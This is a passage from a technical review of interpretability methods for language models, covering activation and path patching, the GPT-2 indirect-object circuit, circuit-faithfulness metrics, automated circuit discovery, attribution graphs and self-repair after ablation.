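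Heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine were among the top 26 for noising, but only one, ranked nineteenth, was among the top 26 for denoising. This is probably because when the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", restoring the signal about which name was repeated gives the later heads no "Mary" to copy. A researcher who used only denoising would find the heads that write the answer but miss most of those that determine which name it should be.

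Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the component's interaction with the rest of the network. They say noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance, although two of the studies that established patching used denoising or its equivalent.

### Three early studies

Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularising causal methods for interpreting networks. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2, using 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. They measured the model's behaviour by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, about 94 times as high.

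Vig and colleagues then kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave chosen neurons the values they had for "man". This gives the pure indirect effect, which they call the natural indirect effect, following Pearl. In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

The effects of single neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap probably comes from their measure of behaviour, because they define each effect as the proportional change in a ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3.

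For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests that "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights. Patching ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six of these ten were in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated this way in a network with random weights. But many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so the ten matched the total partly because the effects of the others cancelled out.

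Atticus Geiger and colleagues used the same operation in 2021 for a different purpose, under the name "interchange intervention". They tested hypotheses about the steps a network goes through by checking whether swapping an activation changed the answer as predicted. For example, the hypothesis might be that a particular layer in a network that adds three numbers stores the sum of the first two. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies that layer's stored value from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 6 to 12, because 4 + 5 replaces 1 + 2 and the 3 stays. The researcher can therefore check for an exact answer, whereas an ordinary patching score shows only that the activation affects the answer.

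Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, where both contain several words such as "every" and "no". Their hypothesis was a tree of intermediate steps, taken from the rules that generated the sentences. A network based on BERT passed the test for parts of the tree, while a simpler network passed for none of it. This approach later grew into the theory of causal abstraction.

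In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They corrupted the input by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), then restored one activation at a time (denoising). Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring a run of neighbouring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

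Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts about a subject, and they edited the weights there to change what the model recalled. Whether tracing predicts where such edits work is a separate question. Later researchers have mostly corrupted the input with a second real sentence instead of noise. Noise can put the early layers into states that no text would produce, and it removes all information about the subject, including that it is a building.

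### What the corrupted input decides

Patching can detect a component only if its activation differs between the two inputs. If M(x) = M(x′), the patch replaces a number with itself, and both scores are zero however much the network depends on the component. The unit u from the earlier example, which always supplies a value of about 10, would score close to zero. In the Mary-and-John task, any head that signals only that a name comes next should have nearly the same output for every sentence built from the template, so patching would miss it too. Researchers often want to exclude such components, because they can then study how the model chooses between names without understanding everything else it does with the sentence. However, a patching result covers only what the chosen corruption changes.

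For example, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" can reveal the components that carry the landmark's identity. Patching between these sentences doesn't reveal the components that detect a question about location, because they behave the same way in both. A researcher could find those components by keeping the Eiffel Tower and changing which of its properties the sentence is about.

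The choice of corrupted input can also change a single unit's scores, as the two example networks show. Suppose the corrupted input is a third input that turns on h2 but not h1. Because h2 is then on in both runs, noising and denoising h1 give the same score, which is 0 in the either-unit network and 1 in the both-units network. Patching h2 in either direction gives 0 in both networks, even though the both-units network can't produce its output without h2.

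Two common corruptions of the Mary-and-John sentence differ in a similar way. One uses three unrelated names, so no name is repeated. The other swaps the two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". After the swap, the repeated name is still in the same place, so a head that only detects the repetition or its position should behave the same. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising with swapped names ranked all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repetition, outside the top 26, while noising with unrelated names ranked one of them second.

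The swap also makes "John" the right answer, so the average logit difference for "Mary" over "John" should go from about 3.6 to about −3.6. Denoising a component that only removes the model's preference for "John", bringing the difference to zero, would then appear to recover half the behaviour. With unrelated names, the difference in the corrupted run should already be near zero, so only a component that favours "Mary" can raise it.

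Noising and denoising tend to agree when the two inputs are very similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared how the two tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads. The rank correlation was 0.996 for a subject-verb agreement task where the inputs differed by one word, and 0.919 for the Mary-and-John task with swapped names. With three unrelated names, it fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Swapping the names increases agreement partly because it hides heads on which the two tests would disagree.

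## From single components to pathways and circuits

To explain how a network produces its answer, researchers have to test the connections between components as well as rank the components by importance. Activation patching may show that one head in GPT-2 small matters at the second "John" and another at the last word, but it can't show whether the later head uses the earlier one's output.

Activation patching changes a component's output for everything that reads it. Path patching changes only what the component sends to one chosen receiver. Suppose A feeds the output Y directly and also through B, where B = A and Y = 3B − 2A. On the clean input A = 1, and on the corrupted input A = 0. These are the results of running the clean input and giving A's corrupted value to different receivers:

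| Receives A's corrupted value | B | Y | Drop in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both B and Y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Only Y | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Patching A as a whole gives a score of 1, which hides a large positive effect through B and a large negative effect along the direct connection.

The two path scores add up to the total effect here because the network is linear. They don't in the example networks, where g switches on h1 and h2. Patching g lowers the output by 1 in both networks. Patching only the connection from g to h1 turns off h1 but leaves h2 on, which doesn't change the output of the either-unit network but lowers the output of the both-units network by 1. Patching only the connection from g to h2 has the same effect, so the path scores total 0 in the either-unit network and 2 in the both-units network.

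In a transformer, every later component can read what a head adds to the residual stream, so isolating one connection takes more work. Wang and colleagues' procedure for a sending head and a receiver is:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the clean sentence again with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean value. Save the input that now reaches the receiver.
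3. Run the clean sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.
4. Measure how much the logit difference drops.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. The MLP layers still change in response, so the "direct" connection includes routes through them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to any set of paths. Testing every complete path from input to output is rarely practical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

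### Tracing the Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards. They first patched the path from each head to the logits at the last token of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 clearly supported the right name, "Mary". These heads gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention and seemed to copy whichever name they attended to. To check this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three heads name mover heads. Two other heads attended to names in the same way but lowered their scores.

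Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Where a head attends depends on its query, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect. Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name.

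The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference was normally 3.55:

| Signal about the name | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
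| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model prefer "John", but reversing the name alone did not. The position seems to be relative to the second "John", since adding words at the start of the sentence made almost no difference.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the information about the first one must already have reached that token. Patching the paths into their values (the information a head copies from the tokens it attends to) revealed heads that detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" back to the first. Others, known as induction heads, attend to the word after the first "John", which they can find because earlier heads have recorded there that the previous word was "John". Patching the repetition-detecting heads with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads, while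 changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced under 8%.

The complete circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Find the word after the first "John" and send a similar signal |
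| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

This explains much more than a list of 26 heads would. It also predicts that repeating "Mary" as well should make the model more likely to choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. The model scored "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

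The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which kept working normally throughout the search. Removing the first MLP layer, or all the later ones together, stopped the model from doing the task, but removing any single later layer did not. The 26 heads therefore account for how information moves between words, but some of the processing along the way remains unexplained.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

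Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit C in a model M. One of them, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F(X) is the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside X. The gap for their circuit was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. In the either-unit network, h1 alone produces the right output on the clean input, so a circuit containing only h1 is perfectly faithful. Completeness asks whether the circuit and the whole network still behave alike after losing the same components K:

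incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is h1, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the network's stays at 1. The score is therefore 1, which shows that the circuit is missing h2. A complete circuit has a low score for every possible K.

Minimality checks for unnecessary components. Each component v must make a difference after the removal of some other set K:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

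Removing only h1 from a circuit containing both hidden units, h1 and h2, does not change the output. But if h2 has already been removed, removing h1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so h1 belongs in the circuit.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test some of them. Incompleteness was low when they removed random sets or whole groups. But when they built up K one head at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the completeness test. Every head passed the minimality test, though the weakest changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

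They also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would have seemed the better explanation, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

### Letting a program search

Finding this circuit took many rounds of patching and interpretation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in place and works back from the output:

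1. Take the next component and one of its incoming connections.
2. Replace what that connection carries with its value on the corrupted input. Keep the corrupted values on all the connections already removed.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the reduced model.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
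5. Repeat for every incoming connection, then move to an earlier component.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC also found all five types of component in the circuit those researchers had identified.

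The either-unit network shows a weakness of removing connections one at a time. If ACDC tests the connection from h1 to Y first, the output stays at 1, so ACDC deletes the connection. It then keeps the connection from h2, because deleting that one too would lower the output to 0. In the opposite order, it would keep the connection from h1 instead. The circuit is faithful either way, but which connection it contains depends on an arbitrary choice of order. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing affected their results. ACDC also missed the negative name movers except at very small thresholds.

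Each test requires another run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by using attribution patching to score every connection at once, then keeping those with the largest scores. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), recovered the hand-built circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But its individual scores were poor. On a Python documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching scores and tended to be about twice as large. In the either-unit network, EAP scores both final connections as 0, so its scores provide no reason to keep either. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most connections, then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone.

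Agreement with a hand-built circuit is a questionable goal anyway, because one missing connection can break a mechanism even if nearly all its parts are present. Hanna and colleagues found that an EAP circuit could contain at least 90% of the components in the hand-built Mary-and-John circuit and still have a faithfulness of 0%. For the task of completing years, faithfulness at the same level of overlap was 51%.

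Mozer and Smolensky used the same general strategy much earlier. They trained a network until its outputs were close enough to the targets, scored every unit, removed the least relevant one, and retrained before scoring again. Like ACDC, their procedure took earlier removals into account, but the retraining changed the remaining weights, whereas ACDC and EAP never change the weights.

In one of their tasks, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features. Two features were enough, but the trained network used nearly all of them because six were partly correlated with the answer. In all 100 trials, five rounds of trimming and retraining left the network with a pair of features that was enough for the task. Random trimming would have succeeded 9.5% of the time. The trimmed network followed a simple rule that the original network didn't use.

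Other researchers in the early 1990s tried to extract a complete procedure from a trained network. Giles, Omlin and others turned recurrent networks into finite state automata, which are lists of states and the rules for moving between them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare modern circuit discovery to this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### What counts as 87%?

A circuit's faithfulness depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, changing one part of the method at a time.

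Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the word positions it specifies. This test matches the original hypothesis most closely, yet the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every word position lowered the scores. Replacing activations with values from single corrupted sentences also tended to lower them, compared with using averages, and averaging over more sentences raised the score.

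The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues average the differences first, which gives 2.5 divided by 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. This second method gave much higher scores on the real data too. The average also hides large errors on individual sentences. Some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

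Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They used a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had written from a known program, so they knew what every connection did. One connection carried only the positions of the letters in the input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection must be in the circuit. But the positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need it. Conmy and colleagues had searched using replacement values from other inputs but compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, so ACDC and two other methods had looked unreliable on this model. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the comparison circuit, and tested connections throughout, all three methods found the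 circuit perfectly.

This explains some of the variation, but it doesn't justify choosing whichever method gives the best score. Whether to divide before or after averaging, for example, has nothing to do with the task.

Later measurements on the same circuit differ just as much. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) replaced the values of the 118 heads outside the circuit with those from a matched corrupted sentence, the logit difference fell by 1.44, about three times the gap of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues found using average values. The logit difference also fell less when all 144 heads were removed (3.68) than when only the circuit's 26 were removed (4.75), because the effect of the other heads depends on whether the circuit is present.

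### Attribution graphs

A circuit of whole heads and MLP layers is coarse, since each of these can do many unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead trace connections between learned features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They do this in a replacement model, where a separately trained network called a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

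feature activations at layer ℓ: aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

rebuilt MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷˡ = Σ W_dec a, summed over the features of layer ℓ and all earlier layers

Here x is the residual stream, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP outputs with few active features. The researchers built transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a small 18-layer model, their largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts.

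To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The resulting model's output matches the original's exactly, but only by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two models compute the output in the same way.

With everything else frozen, the connections between features are linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

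A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where w is the total weight of all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. This is the activation-times-weight product that Sanger used in 1989, extended to connections between hidden components. If two features have activations of 2 and 1 and connect to a third with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the edges are 1 and −0.3, and the third feature receives 0.7. Indirect effects appear as chains of edges.

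The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand. In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and then to features for saying "DAG".

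The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions on the original. They change the activity along a feature's direction and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. The results were "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This is stronger evidence for the main paths than for the exact size of any edge. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for making these graphs on open-weights models. By late 2026, Barez and colleagues were treating replacement models as a separate branch of circuit discovery and citing calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable.

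The error terms are one gap in the graphs, because they affect later features but have no incoming edges to explain them. Attention is a larger gap, because attribution graphs trace the information that attention heads move but take where the heads attend as given. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each head into two parts along these lines, one that determines where to attend and one that determines what information to move. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

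In the Mary-and-John task, freezing attention would remove the central step, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. A graph with frozen attention could show "Mary" moving from its place in the sentence to the output, but not how the repetition of "John" caused the model to choose "Mary".

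## Redundancy: when other components make up for a removed one

Removing one hidden unit from the either-unit network doesn't change the output on the clean input, even though the two units together produce all of it. Removing a unit that does nothing also leaves the output unchanged, so a removal score near zero can mean either that the component does nothing or that other components make up for its removal.

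Karl Lashley encountered this problem in rats. Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that destroying any part of the cortex made rats partly lose a maze habit, and that equal amounts of damage caused equal loss wherever the damage was. Damage had to exceed 15% of the cortex to have a serious effect in a complex maze, while even 50% had no serious effect in a simpler one. Beach (1961) explains in *Karl Spencer Lashley* that Lashley used *mass action* to mean that the loss depends on how much cortex is missing, not which part, and *equipotentiality* to mean that any part of an area can do the work of the whole. Rats trained to tell triangles from circles lost the habit when Lashley removed all of the visual cortex, but kept it if any tenth of that area remained.

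These principles predict different removal scores. The either-unit network's hidden units are equipotential, so the output stays at 1 until both are removed. If the output were (h1 + h2)/2 instead, each removal would lower it by 0.5, as mass action predicts, and removing one unit at a time would measure each unit's contribution well.

Lashley found that the same tissue could be specialised for one task and interchangeable with other tissue for another. Rats lost a habit based on brightness only after damage to the visual area. Yet destroying that area harmed the maze habit as much as destroying any other area of the same size, even in rats that had been blind while they learned the maze. Lashley acknowledged that the maze results could mean either that specialised cells were scattered evenly through the cortex or that there were no specialised cells.

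### Spare units in small networks

Mozer and Smolensky found that removing a hidden unit often left a network's performance above the level they had trained it to reach, even without retraining. This surprised them, because the usual view was that a network with too many hidden units would use all of them to memorise its examples. They took the result to mean that the solution wasn't spread over all the units. It could also mean that several units did the same thing, so that removing any one of them did little harm.

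Segee and Carter, in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks* (1991), tested whether extra weights protect a network. They trained networks of 150 to 250 weights to compute the sine of a number. While training identical copies, they used Mozer and Smolensky's method to remove the least relevant unit every 500 passes through the data. Then they set each weight to zero in turn.

In one typical pair, the full network had 180 weights and the pruned one had 62. Removing any one of several weights from the full network raised the typical error by at least 0.707, which is the error from always answering zero. The pruned network was about as fragile. Nearly every weight it had kept matched one in the full network, and pruning had mostly removed small weights, so the removed weights had been closer to unused than to backups for other weights.

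The pronunciation network NETtalk tolerated damage well, so its tolerance must have come from more than its size. The task probably matters too. If a network has to output a sine curve, any change to the curve counts as an error, whereas a network that chooses among categories can still give the same answer after small changes.

### Backup heads

In the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's backup name movers only after removing the three main name movers. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three main heads lowers the logit difference from 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

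A backup differs from the units in the either-unit network because it does little until the main component fails. A small network can reproduce this. Let s be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, with a main unit m, a backup r and an output Y:

m = s

r = max(0, s − m)

Y = m + r

| Clean input | m | r | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove r | 1 | 0 | 1 |
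| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup like r from an irrelevant unit. Suppose another unit, n, also feeds Y with a weight of 1 but is always 0. In the intact network, r and n have the same activation (0), the same gradient (1) and the same removal score (0). They differ only after m is removed, when removing r lowers the output to 0 and removing n still does nothing. Denoising also fails to distinguish them, because copying r's clean value of 0 into the corrupted run has no effect.

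The paper's method therefore measures each head's removal effect twice, with the main heads present and with them gone, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the heads that the method picked out at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which confirms that these heads were making up for the loss. The method requires the researcher to know which main components to remove.

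### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing units. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared the resulting fall in the top token's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit.

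Removing a layer should lower the output logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers lose its output too. For most layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. When a middle layer was removed, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

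Part of this response came from late MLP layers rather than from other heads taking over. These layers tend to lower the top token's logit in this model, and they lower it less when the attention layer promoting that token is removed. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, they produced nearly all of the response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

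self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in the later layers of all these models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the right token's logit rose after the removal.

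Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair does limited harm to circuit discovery, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. This argument is weaker for components near the cutoff. Repair can also hide most of the effect of a circuit's central heads, as it did with the three name movers.

### What causes self-repair

Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number (S′ instead of S), which raises the logits that remain. If nothing else responds,

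change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets 38% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they warn against treating the figure as precise.

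A second cause is that later components may have been opposing the removed one. If one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small sets of MLP units, which varied between prompts. In Llama-7B, the most responsive unit in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Some attention heads have the same effect. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, so it suppresses that token less when the heads promoting it are removed.

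Other heads may also compensate for a removed head. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it signals to later heads that it is done. In support, they found that GPT-2 small's backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text, and also when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. But induction heads don't seem to have such replacements, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to every job.

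*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured these causes separately in GPT-2 XL. Removing the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, caused 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and changes in other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. When the researchers removed twenty heads or more, the other components contributed at least twice as much as the weaker suppression. Compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M when they stored the heads' weights at lower precision instead of removing the heads.

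Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP units carried over half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core units gradually from their normal value to their value for the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component supported the right answer:

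support = own + γ × dose

The dose is 1 at the core's normal value and −1 at the opposite value, and γ is a constant for each later component. A component's support followed roughly a straight line as the dose changed, whereas it would have stayed flat and then risen if the component switched on only after damage. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at others fairly well. Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning those components worked against the core. One such unit in Gemma-2-9B opposed the right answer in the intact model but supported it once the core was changed enough, because the unit still opposed the core, which was then pushing towards the wrong answer.

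This is good evidence that apparent repair can happen without any component changing its role, but weaker evidence that all repair works this way. The backup r in the small network also follows a straight line, r = 1 − m on the clean input, yet it does take over from m. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

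In some models, neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. Removing a layer from these models should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup name movers.

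### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied cases like these long before researchers ablated attention heads. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that an event depends causally on C if it would happen with C and would not happen without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered it. The shattering depends on neither throw, yet it seems wrong to say that neither caused it. This is *overdetermination*, and the either-unit network is an example. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

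Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept Lewis's test but allowed it to be applied under a chosen contingency, with some other variables held fixed. In the preemption case, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. In the backup network, if we hold r at its actual value of 0, removing m lowers the output from 1 to 0, so m caused the output.

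In the either-unit network, the output depends on h1 only under a contingency that sets h2 to 0, although its actual value is 1. Halpern and Pearl's original definition allows this contingency because h1 still keeps the output at 1, so each unit counts as a cause. A later version by Halpern allows only contingencies that hold units at their actual values. Under that version, h1 and h2 together are a cause, and each unit is only part of it.

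McGrath and colleagues ask whether credit for the output should go to a removed layer or to the components that compensate for it, and suggest that this framework might help. In the backup network, the framework clearly credits m and not r, which was inactive. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also tests under a contingency, but its contingency is that the main heads have been removed. It finds the heads that would produce the answer in that case, which aren't necessarily the ones that produced it in the intact model. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about both sets of heads.

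Choosing the contingency is the hard part, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and vastly more larger sets. Mueller notes that preemption is easier to search for than overdetermination, because researchers can remove components they already know about and see what becomes important. With overdetermination, they have no such starting point, so Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. This would reveal both units of the either-unit network, and it would also reveal r if the researcher tries a value above zero.

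Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several components often push towards the same answer, but their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Mueller nevertheless argues that a faster search doesn't justify missing a few causes. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will keep missing the more redundant kinds.

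Suppression that weakens after a removal fits neither category. In that case, the small drop in the logit correctly measures the removed component's total effect, because no other component would have supplied the rest.

### Enough to flip an answer, but not needed to keep it

Patching and ablation can also disagree when nothing responds to the intervention at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model that adds up the contributions of several components and answers A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. Let cᵢ(A) and cᵢ(B) be component i's contributions on two inputs that call for these answers. Starting from input B,

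patching in the value from A changes the total by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B)

removing the component changes the total by −cᵢ(B)

Neither quantity limits the other. In Khemais's example, every component contributes −½ on input B and 1 on input A. With two components, the totals are:

| Input B | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −½ | −½ | −1 | B |
| Patch component 1 | 1 | −½ | ½ | A |
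| Remove component 1 | 0 | −½ | −½ | B |

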